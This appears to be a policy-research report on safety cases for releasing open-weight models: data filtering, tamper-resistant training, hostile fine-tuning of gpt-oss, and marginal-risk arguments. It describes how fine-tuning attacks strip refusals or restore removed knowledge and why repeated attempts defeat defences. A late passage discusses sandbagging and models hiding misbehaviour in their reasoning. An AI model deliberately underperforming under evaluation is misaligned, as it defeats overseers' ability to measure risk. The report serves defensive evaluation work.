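Their full filter works in two stages. The first searches each document for suspicious terms and keeps any document with fewer than two, so more than 90% of documents skip the second stage. In the second, a small language model reads the rest and estimates whether each document contains the unwanted knowledge. This added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The researchers also tried a simpler version that skips the second stage and discards every document the word search flags. It removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training.

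The researchers measured what the models had learned with the biology part of WMDP. They first had to correct it, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original questions, against 25% for random guessing. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. Their scores on unrelated subjects, common sense and reading showed no overall loss.

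The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on biology papers related to the removed material. The attacks ran for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning the material. The best earlier safeguards, which developers add after pre-training, had failed at least ten times sooner. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the removed knowledge, although it quickly undid one of those earlier safeguards.

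#### Knowledge supplied at the time of use

A filtered model can still understand a document that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and asked each one with and without a summary of the relevant paper. The filtered models did well when given the summary. An operator could therefore use a search engine to supply the missing knowledge.

It is unclear how much this matters. The researchers argue that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, and a model with knowledge of a subject may likewise search more effectively than one without it. They know of no direct test of this in large models. Answering a question with the summary attached is also much easier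 than carrying out a real project, where nobody has already picked out the right paper.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to close the gap with circuit-breaking, a form of later training that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics. Models with this protection failed to answer even when they had the summary. But when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the summaries, every defence failed, including filtering and circuit-breaking together. They also tried teaching the models false biology and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

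#### Filtering smaller pieces of text

Filters that discard whole documents lose a lot of harmless text and still miss dangerous passages inside ordinary documents. Even short passages can teach a model something. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from an English training collection because a few documents contained French phrases. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite this case as a reason to filter individual tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medicine while preserving the rest of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models this small cannot do anything truly dangerous.

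They express the effect as a "compute slowdown". Let C be the computing power used to train the filtered model, and let C₀ be the amount with which an unfiltered model would become equally good at predicting medical text. The slowdown is

S = C / C₀

For the largest models, the slowdown S was more than 7,000 with token filtering and about 30 with document filtering. The token-filtered model was as bad at medicine as an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. The slowdown increased with model size, which is encouraging for developers of larger models. On medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing.

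The figure of 7,000 compares two models trained from scratch, so it doesn't measure the extra effort required of an attacker. An attacker starts with a finished model that is already capable in language, biology and chemistry, and only has to add the missing subject. Rathi and Radford tested that separately, and found their filtered models ten times more robust to hostile fine-tuning than models treated with a leading method for removing knowledge after training. This much smaller figure is more relevant to a safety case.

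A filter also has to recognise the material it should remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies labelling huge collections accurately as the main difficulty, and proposes directing the unwanted knowledge into one part of the network, which the developer can then remove. Earlier work of this kind succeeded even when the labels missed half the harmful examples, a level at which ordinary filtering fails. Rathi and Radford are more optimistic about filtering. They found that a poor classifier can still work if the developer sets it to discard more text and has enough computing power for pre-training, though this also removes more harmless knowledge.

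#### OpenAI's comparison

One test on a much more capable model had a different result. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it reused an earlier model's filter for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Its hosted model o4-mini, which performs similarly on general tests, was trained without that cut. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both models and expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but it did not.

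The results could mean that reducing the data did not produce an easy gain in safety, but also that an attacker might not gain much by putting the data back. The second reading is less reassuring if a model learns as much from half the data as from all of it because it already has the knowledge, since an attacker would then not need to restore anything.

The result does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a collection leaves many copies of most facts, whereas the filter in *Deep Ignorance* was meant to remove them all. The two models compared may also differ in other ways. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work but depends on the details, and complain that developers rarely report how much they filtered. Merely stating that the data was filtered is weak evidence, so a developer that wants credit for filtering in a safety case should say what it removed and show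 that the finished model lacks the knowledge.

Filtering's success in biology may not extend to other dangers. Attackers and defenders in computer security need much of the same knowledge, so a model that had never read about software flaws would be less useful for finding and fixing them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *Second Key Update* that strong coding ability is valuable to customers and also useful in attacks. Filtering also seems to work poorly against simple behaviour such as offensive language, which a model can relearn from little data.

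### Training a model to resist tampering

In another approach, "unlearning", a developer leaves the training data unchanged and trains the finished model to lose particular knowledge. This often hides the knowledge without erasing it, and Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the unlearning. Researchers have therefore tried to make the loss last. In one method, they simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights until those attacks stop working.

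*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one such method, TAR, and described it as the first to prove robust under the 28 attacks considered, some of which ran for up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues then retested TAR and another published defence. They used the protected models that the developers had released, and only the kinds of attack that the developers had claimed the defences could resist.

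Qi and colleagues first repeated the original attacks, running each one five times. Fine-tuning involves some randomness, for example in the order of the examples, so two runs with the same settings can end differently. The TAR paper had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded. Those results fell within the range Qi and colleagues observed, but the best run of every attack brought the model's score on dangerous biology above 60%, close to that of the unprotected model. The other defence failed in much the same way.

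A little arithmetic shows why an average result is the wrong measure. Suppose one attempt has a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

The attacker works in private, can try as many times as the budget allows, and keeps only the best modified copy. A defence that holds in most trials therefore still fails, because the attacker needs only one success.

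Scores also depended on how the questions were asked. One version of TAR did no better than guessing on the standard biology test, but scored above 45% when the researchers put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers. The model still had knowledge that the standard test had missed. TAR's inventors released a version that fixed this flaw, but it often responded with gibberish to harmless questions, such as what microbiology is. On a test of school mathematics, the original model scored 74% and both protected versions scored below 5%. Both also complied with harmful requests on other subjects more often than the original did.

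Qi and colleagues compare the problem with burglary ratings for safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful to buyers because it specifies the attacker, the tools and the time, even though it doesn't guarantee that nobody will ever open the safe. They want developers to make similarly limited claims about models. They also accept that a defence may be worth having even if it only makes attacks harder or prevents accidental damage.

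Later tests also found these methods lacking. Five of the 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested were specially protected versions of one Llama-3 model, including one protected with TAR, and all five had at least one serious weakness. Casper and colleagues find that a defence's inventors consistently report more resistance than other researchers do. Papers that introduce a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples or steps, while the best result that other researchers have confirmed is several hundred steps. A reviewer of a safety case should therefore give little weight to a durability figure until someone with no stake in the method has tried to defeat it.

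Even a confirmed figure for resistance to fine-tuning would cover only one way of tampering with a model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that such resistance is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance, because someone who runs a model at home may not need to retrain it to get past its safeguards.

The poor record of tamper-resistant training is weaker evidence against data filtering, because Hossain and colleagues mainly tested whether models would still refuse, not whether they lacked the knowledge to comply. But outsiders have made fewer attempts to defeat filtering, and its strongest results come from the people who built the filters.

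### What removal costs, and what else an attacker could do

This evidence can support a claim about the resources an attacker would need to make a released model dangerous, which is useful only in comparison with the attacker's other options. None of it shows that doing so is impossible, because anyone with enough data and training can restore what a developer took out.

Let r be the cost of making the released model dangerous, and a the cost of the attacker's next best way to get equal help, such as another model or a hired expert. The release saves the attacker a − r if r is less than a, and nothing otherwise. Without any safeguard, r would be zero and the release would save the attacker all of a. The figures in the table are invented.

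| Situation | Cost of making the release dangerous | Cost of the next best option | Saving to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only, no comparable model available | $100 | $50,000 | $49,900 |
| Durable safeguard, no comparable model available | $80,000 | $50,000 | Nothing |
| Durable safeguard, but someone has posted a derivative | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Refusals only, comparable model already free | $100 | $0 | Nothing |

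In the first row, the safeguard works as its developer claims but makes almost no difference. In the last row, the attacker gains nothing, but the safeguard is not the reason. A developer that relies on a durable safeguard has to show that r is at least as large as a, and that nobody is likely to remove the safeguard and share the resulting model.

Researchers usually report durability in training steps, which are a poor guide to r. Casper and colleagues warn that even if a model resists thousands of steps, carrying them out may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which comes to about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. That is much longer than minutes, but $100 is hardly an obstacle to anyone planning serious harm.

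The attacks did not fully restore the knowledge, so $100 is not necessarily enough to defeat the filter. It is closer to a lower limit on r for that method and that data, and nobody has established the upper limit. The amount of text that the filter removed, under a tenth of the documents, is a rough guide. If those documents were of average length, an attacker who obtained all of them could train the model on them for less than a tenth of the original computing cost. The attacker would probably need much less, because the filter deliberately removed a lot of harmless material too.

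Larger models cost more to attack because the computing needed for each step rises roughly in proportion to model size. The $100 attack would cost around $10,000 on a model a hundred times larger. That would deter many individuals, but it is a tiny fraction of the cost of building a leading model from scratch. We don't know whether the safeguard would last for as many steps on a larger model, which might relearn the material faster.

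Computing may not be the main obstacle for an attacker, however. An attacker also has to find suitable text, recognise which parts matter and judge whether the modified model's answers are correct. Novices, whom a dangerous model would help most, may be unable to judge the answers. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much the need for data hinders attackers. A reviewer would learn more about r from a study that gave teams of different skill the same filtered model, and recorded their time, spending and success, than from another count of training steps.

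Until someone runs such a study, a developer can model its claim on the safe rating by stating which kinds of modification it tested, with what budget and data, how many times it repeated each attempt, and how much ability the model recovered. It should also report how the safeguard affected the model's ordinary usefulness, and let outsiders repeat the attacks. The claim would need a review date, because the next best option gets cheaper as other models appear, and better fine-tuning methods can lower r.

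The evidence about accidental loss of safeguards is stronger. An operator who fine-tunes a model for harmless work isn't looking for a weakness, so the developer doesn't have to account for the worst possible attack. In *Deep Ignorance*, further training on encyclopedia text did not restore the biology knowledge that filtering had removed from the models. A developer that repeated this test with the kinds of data its customers use, and got the same result, could reasonably claim that ordinary adaptation will not bring the knowledge back.

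## Testing what a model can do after hostile fine-tuning

A developer that cannot rely on refusals or filters can still argue that its model lacks dangerous capabilities (an inability argument). This argument holds up better after release than the alternatives because it doesn't depend on safeguards.

The developer has to support the argument by estimating the model's worst-case capability, which is the most the model can do in a dangerous field after a capable adversary has fine-tuned and equipped it. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues describe the tests in enough detail for readers to compare them with what the argument requires.

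### What the argument requires

Clymer and colleagues divide the inability argument into six premises:

- The testers have identified the strategies by which people, or the AI system itself, could use an unrestricted model to cause the harm.
- They have designed proxy tasks such that a model that fails the tasks could not carry out those strategies.
- The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning.
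- Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has for these tasks.
- The model will remain incapable throughout its deployment, even as it learns or people modify it.
- The testers are good enough at finding harmful strategies to compete with real adversaries.

Proxy tasks are necessary because it would be dangerous to test directly whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Clymer and colleagues give the example of terrorists who ask a chatbot for detailed instructions on building a biological weapon. The proxy task might be a set of related questions, with a score above 50% as the warning sign. A low score is reassuring only if a model that cannot answer the questions could not help the terrorists in some other way.

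A single demonstration can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but proving that it lacks the ability is much harder, because a poor score may only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way. To rule this out, testers fine-tune the model. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to imitate worked examples of the task. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task itself, and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

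Clymer and colleagues consider failure after supervised fine-tuning stronger evidence of inability than failure after reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage intelligent exploration. If the model never finds a successful approach, there is nothing for the training to reinforce. Supervised fine-tuning can miss abilities too. The examples may be too few or too similar, the training may go wrong, or the model may be able to do the task by a method that the examples don't show. A sufficiently advanced model might also deliberately resist the training. Researchers don't yet understand well when these problems arise, so the reliability of fine-tuning is one of the hardest premises to establish.

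The premise about later changes is especially hard to establish for a published model, because the developer cannot withdraw the model if someone finds a better way to use it. So the developer has to forecast what later methods might add and leave a safety margin for them.

Showing that the testers can compete with real adversaries is also difficult. Testers will miss some strategies and are unlikely to find the best scaffolding for a given task. The developer therefore has to work out who the adversaries might be, what resources they have and how motivated they are. According to Casper and colleagues, people download gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone. Very few of them want to cause harm, but together they will try far more things than any test team could.

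### The adversary OpenAI assumed

Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar computing budget. This adversary can train an existing model substantially further but cannot build one like gpt-oss from scratch. An adversary who could would need the released model much less.

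The difference between these two adversaries may be smaller than it sounds. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per hour, that comes to about $6.3 million, also a seven-figure sum. The estimate leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, so expertise is probably a bigger obstacle than the price of the final run.

The danger threshold was the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The framework tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They did not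 fine-tune it for self-improvement because they considered it far below the High threshold there and thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, a hosted model it had judged to be below High. For biology, it used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. If gpt-oss is no more capable than o3 after hostile fine-tuning, and o3 is below High, then gpt-oss should be too. OpenAI also compared the model with human experts where it had their scores. It tested three open-weight models as well, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but that comparison supports a separate argument about what a release adds to existing models.

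The comparison with o3 leaves little room for error because METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, describes o3 as close to the High threshold. OpenAI had also begun treating another of its hosted models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology and chemistry shortly before releasing gpt-oss.

### Results in biology

For the biology version, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to use a web browser better and trained it further on specialist material. Its scores rose on many tests, mostly because it no longer refused and could browse the web.

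According to the paper's abstract, the fine-tuned model underperforms o3. This is nearly true of OpenAI's own biology tests, where the model scored lower than o3 on all but one. The exception was a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that specialists rarely write down, on which it scored one percentage point higher. The abstract omits the results of four other tests, which SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran with OpenAI. On average, the model performed about as well as o3 on those tests.

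OpenAI's model card gives a somewhat different account from the paper, and it covers the released version of gpt-oss rather than a near-final one. In the model card, o3 also scores higher than gpt-oss on tacit knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts that lead at 1.2 percentage points. The model card also reports that SecureBio rated gpt-oss below o3 in overall reliability and depth, after an assessment that included longer design tasks and manual probing as well as fixed question sets.

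These differences are small, and Wallace and colleagues warn that the uncertainty on some tests is several percentage points. Together, the results suggest that the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 or somewhat worse, but they don't establish a consistent gap between them.

The comparison with human experts is more informative, because it shows which abilities the model still lacked.

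| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above it |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Above the first, not above the second |
| ProtocolQA, finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the consensus | Below both |
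| TroubleshootingBench, finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below it |

The model did better than experts on long written answers in its biology tests, and the argument that it lacks dangerous capabilities rests mainly on its weakness at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Relying on this weakness is reasonable, since a novice who follows written instructions will probably make mistakes and need help to correct them. But saying that the model is weak at troubleshooting is a much narrower claim than saying that it knows too little biology to be dangerous.

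It also makes the conclusion sensitive to two tests. METR noticed the same pattern with o3, which had exceeded the expert scores in all of the four biology evaluations except ProtocolQA. One of the outside reviewers' recommendations was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap.

TroubleshootingBench is less likely to reward memorised answers, because PhD scientists wrote it from procedures that are not available online. However, OpenAI compared models with experts on only 52 questions. Suppose a model could answer 30% of all such questions. Its score on a random set of 52 would have a standard deviation of

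√(0.3 × 0.7 / 52) ≈ 6 percentage points

A slightly easier selection of questions could therefore lift that model to the expert score of 36.4%.

### Results in cybersecurity

The cybersecurity tests consisted of capture-the-flag challenges and network exercises. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the contestant has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking a cipher or exploiting a deliberately vulnerable program. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 challenges, which were at high-school or college level or had no assigned level, and kept professional ones for the final test. In the five network exercises, the model had to plan and carry out several steps in sequence on emulated computer networks.

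Fine-tuning slightly improved the model's score on professional challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error and the model still scored below o3. No model completed any network exercise without hints. The paper implies that hints led to some successes, while OpenAI reports in the model card that no model succeeded even with hints. Wallace and colleagues expect that a security professional could complete all five exercises, but they did not test any professionals.

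The zero result is good evidence about the model as Wallace and colleagues tested it. They argue that failing these exercises strongly suggests a model lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks on its own, though succeeding would not prove that it has High capability. The exercises are simpler than real company networks, so a model that cannot complete them should do worse against a real one.

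The result on professional challenges depends more on how many tries an attacker gets. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. The curve has the form

S(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where S(k) is the share of challenges solved within k attempts and p is the chance of success on one attempt. The exponent α allows for the fact that a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If α is 1, every attempt is a fresh chance, and if it is lower, each further attempt adds less. Suppose p is 7% and α is 0.5 (both values are invented). The 367 attempts are then worth only √367 ≈ 19 independent ones, and S comes to about 75%. With fully independent attempts, the attacker would have needed just 19.

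Wallace and colleagues call the estimate naive and sensibly use it to distinguish two kinds of attacker. Hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably deter an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, but someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own machine can keep trying. OpenAI's main score allows 12 attempts per challenge, so a developer would need to report results for far more attempts to claim that its model can't help the second kind of attacker.

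### METR's review

OpenAI sought outside criticism of its method before it ran the experiments on gpt-oss. In October 2025, METR published an account of its part in this review. METR had made 17 recommendations, six of them highly urgent. OpenAI counts nine as adopted. METR lists eight as implemented in its table and considers one more partly addressed, which may explain the difference.

METR believes OpenAI at least partly addressed all six urgent recommendations. For instance, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated models' performance, and added training material in which laboratory procedures contained deliberate errors. It also described the assumed adversary more clearly. It did less about the non-urgent recommendations, and ran only two of the six additional evaluations METR had recommended.

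OpenAI only partly met the urgent request for clear criteria for the High threshold. METR reports that OpenAI has not published any criteria and bases its decisions on a holistic assessment of test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. OpenAI says in the model card that it clarified the criteria, and it gives 36.4% as an indicative threshold on TroubleshootingBench. It doesn't explain how many such thresholds a model would have to pass, so readers cannot tell which results would have led OpenAI to withhold the weights.

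This is a serious gap for a safety case, because the developer is supposed to justify the threshold as well as the measurement. A reviewer who knows only the scores has to trust the developer's interpretation of them.

METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that were about bringing out dangerous capabilities or adding evaluations, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be implemented within 14 business days. The material reviewers first saw contained preliminary results for o4-mini, a different model. METR did not assess gpt-oss as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release it, both of which a reviewer of a safety case would have to do.

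METR was also not fully independent. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between an early draft and the published paper. Those differences concerned the criteria for High, the point on which METR was least satisfied. OpenAI considers unpublished drafts confidential, as companies commonly do, but the removal left readers with less information about the most important open question.

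### Where the gaps fall

The table sets the evidence from the gpt-oss study against the six premises.

| Premise | What supports it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have identified the harmful strategies | Hostile fine-tuning in the two fields that OpenAI considered most plausible | No such training for self-improvement |
| Failing the proxy tasks rules out the harm | Outside specialists helped to design and run several biology tests | No published rule for turning scores into a High rating |
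| The model fails even after fine-tuning | Below experts at troubleshooting, 0% on network exercises without hints | Above experts on some biology tests, and more attempts raise the cybersecurity score |
| Fine-tuning reliably brings out ability | OpenAI used its most effective reinforcement learning methods | Small data sets, and a supervised trial only in cybersecurity |
| The model remains incapable after later changes | The assumed adversary can do substantial further training | Retraining by better-resourced organisations lies outside the assumptions |
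| Testers can compete with real adversaries | OpenAI has better methods and staff than most attackers | Simple scaffolding, and 14 business days to act on outside advice |

The premise that the model fails after fine-tuning has the most direct support. The next premise is less secure because OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning fails to produce an ability, Clymer and colleagues consider that weaker evidence that the model lacks it. They wrote in March 2024, before developers had made reinforcement learning central to training their most capable models, so their ranking may no longer hold. Still, the published results don't show how much extensive supervised fine-tuning in biology would have added.

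OpenAI tried supervised fine-tuning in cybersecurity, but it did not improve gpt-oss's performance. The worked examples were all successful solutions by an earlier version of o3, so they could not include methods that only human experts knew. The trial makes it less likely that gpt-oss had hidden skills at about the level of o3, but it is weaker evidence about what a team of specialists could have trained it to do.

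### How a test can understate ability

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model for several reasons. Their training sets were fairly small and covered the fields unevenly. In cybersecurity, they had many challenges about ciphers but no real examples of zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. An attacker with such examples might achieve more with the same budget. Further pre-training could also add knowledge that the adversary's reinforcement learning would not.

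Their scaffolding was also simple, with just a browser or a command line. Other researchers have improved results by having one part of a system track progress and delegate tasks to the other parts. An attacker could also add specialised security software or combine gpt-oss with other models. OpenAI tested a version of repeated sampling in which the model chooses the best of several possible next steps, but none of the extra methods it tried in cybersecurity improved scores by more than four percentage points.

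Better scaffolding may matter more than those trials suggest. Most of the failures that Wallace and colleagues observed in cybersecurity came from general weaknesses. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early. Software that manages time and records what the model has tried addresses these problems, and people are already building it for commercial reasons. If it works, it could make the model better at cyberattacks without anyone intending it.

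Some actors also have more money and skill than OpenAI assumed. They may be able to train a model themselves, but starting from a finished one would still save them time. METR gives the example of an actor that isn't hostile, a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights, which would be outside the study's assumptions. An attacker with a small budget could then start from those weights and benefit from training they could not have afforded.

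Casper and colleagues note that researchers have rarely studied modifications other than fine-tuning as deliberate attacks on protected models. They also cite evidence that training a model on a few examples and letting it reason for longer can together raise its abilities well above the advertised level. Wallace and colleagues used extra computing on the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, taking the most common answer from several attempts, and found no gain, though this result covers only that method on that test.

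Clymer and colleagues warn that advanced systems might deliberately perform below their real ability during testing, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning partly addresses this because it rewards the model for succeeding, but a model that recognised the purpose of the training might try to avoid learning from it. Wallace and colleagues do not list this among their study's limitations. Nothing in their results suggests that it happened, and wasting time on slow commands looks like ordinary incompetence, although deliberate failure could look much the same.

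Testers can look for signs of deliberate failure in the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. OpenAI says it avoided training gpt-oss directly to make this reasoning look acceptable, because such training can teach models to hide misbehaviour. Avoiding it makes the reasoning more useful as evidence. A developer could report whether its testers searched the reasoning for these signs, and how many attempts they examined.

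Some of the errors point towards overestimation. OpenAI's testers had better training methods than most attackers, and Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. Training on questions similar to those in the tests may also raise scores more than it raises practical ability. The study may well overstate the danger from novices, the group at whom the High threshold in biology is aimed, but it is much less conservative about a specialist team with a few years to improve the scaffolding.

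### Later models and other developers

The results describe a model from August 2025, when Wallace and colleagues considered even the best models much less skilled than expert offensive security researchers. That is no longer a safe assumption. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American AI developer Thinking Machines, cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. The model also wrote working exploits without human guidance.

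Mythos Preview's achievements show that a developer releasing an open-weight model stronger than gpt-oss in 2026 cannot cite the gpt-oss results as evidence about its own model. The developer would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new model and probably design harder tests, since a score of 0% is informative only about models too weak to complete the exercises. The achievements do not show that OpenAI was wrong about gpt-oss, because Mythos Preview is far more capable.

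In a paper published in March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing hostile fine-tuning before release. They also found no standard procedure for it. They warn that without one, developers may miss dangerous abilities or have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good in ordinary tests.

Thinking Machines has since reported a fine-tuning study of its own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It trained versions that comply with harmful requests and tested them on weapons-related and cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss to perform better at such tasks, but Thinking Machines does not describe doing this.

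This narrower test might capture much of the danger in biology, because most of the improvement in gpt-oss came from removing refusals and from the browser. But that might not hold for another model, especially one with less training in using tools before release. A developer that only removes the refusals learns what an attacker could do with the model by taking that step alone. It would need a second round of training to find out what a more determined attacker could do.

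## Comparing the release with what is already available

A developer whose model has some dangerous ability can still argue that releasing it changes little, because people who want to do harm can already get the same help elsewhere. Thinking Machines relied mainly on this argument when it released Inkling. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI also gave it more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier models.

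### What marginal risk means

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. The definition does not cover accidents. "Marginal" here means additional, and the increase can be large.

Their framework borrows from computer security, where analysts describe an attacker and the existing defences before they estimate a risk. For each form of misuse, the analyst works through six steps:

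- Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
- Describe the risk that exists without open models.
- Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
- Assess the evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
- Consider how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps with the help of open models.
- State the uncertainties and assumptions.

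Kapoor and colleagues applied this approach to two cases. In the first, attackers use software to search automatically for flaws in other people's programs. Free tools had done this for years, and defenders used them too. As of February 2024, the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models for this purpose. They also doubted that a company hosting a model could tell an attacker's requests from those of a legitimate security tester, so keeping the weights private might not prevent much. They judged the marginal risk to be low.

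They came to the opposite conclusion about non-consensual sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them with earlier techniques. But users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once someone posts the fine-tuned model, people with no technical skill can run it on a phone or laptop. There were already documented victims, and the available defences were weak.

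The cybersecurity finding is now out of date. It depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, and on better models not dramatically changing the balance between attack and defence. After Anthropic's 2026 report on what Mythos Preview could do, a developer can't take either for granted. The six steps still apply, but someone has to repeat them for each new generation of models.

Few people make this comparison thoroughly. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against their framework and found six incomplete, though their conclusions may still be right. Some of the 25 researchers worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, so they had an interest in asking critics for more evidence. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also reported in 2026 that most evaluations still fail to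 compare models systematically with a baseline.

Even a complete analysis would not settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their framework cannot weigh benefits against risks and does not cover unforeseen dangers.

### "Adds little" and "is safe"

For a particular release, the argument has four premises:

1. People who might misuse the model can already obtain certain other models and tools, which form the baseline.
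2. After hostile fine-tuning, the new model would help them at most slightly more than the baseline would after the same treatment.
3. The new model does not make that help much cheaper or easier to get.
4. The baseline will stay available whether or not the developer releases the new model.

If all four are true, the release adds little risk. It does not follow that the model is safe, because none of the premises concerns whether the existing risk is acceptable. Let B be the risk that already exists, M the risk the release adds, and T the highest total that society should accept. The marginal test is that M is small. The safety claim is

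B + M ≤ T

Suppose T is 1 on some scale and M is 0.05. If B is 0.3, the release passes both tests. If B is 2, it still passes the marginal test, although the total is about twice what anyone should accept.

Buhl and colleagues took the idea of arguing by comparison from European railway regulators, who require that the older system used for comparison has already proved acceptably safe in use. Nobody has shown this for the open-weight models now in circulation.

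*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 performed comparably to gpt-oss on OpenAI's multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge in biology, and that the best models came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance. A developer that compared the open models only with one another would conclude that none of them added much, and would miss how close they all were to the experts.

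### The assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026), the release announcement of 15 July, describes a model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active at a time. The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines' first AI model 'Inkling'* quotes the company's assessment that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". The company asked whether publishing the weights would add materially to the risk from existing open-weight models. Given its assessment of Inkling, it did not have to argue that a leading model was safe.

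Thinking Machines began with three groups of internal tests on Inkling. One covered weapons and cyberattacks, and measured the model's knowledge and its ability to apply it in realistic settings. Another covered a broad range of misuse, including tasks where the model used tools. The last paired harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The company reports that Inkling's results in all three were in line with those of other open-weight models.

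Four outside organisations then tested the model before release. Scale AI looked for violations of Thinking Machines' usage rules, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including some about self-harm. FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model detected it was being tested. According to Thinking Machines, none of them found an ability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, or safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have.

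In Thinking Machines' fine-tuning study, the versions of the model that complied with harmful requests remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

#### Why "no advance" was not enough

Thinking Machines says that finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling could make existing capabilities easier to use because it handles images and audio, is easy to customise, or is accessible. For example, a person who can't describe a failed experiment in words might photograph it. This question corresponds to the third premise, which a developer can overlook if it only compares test scores.

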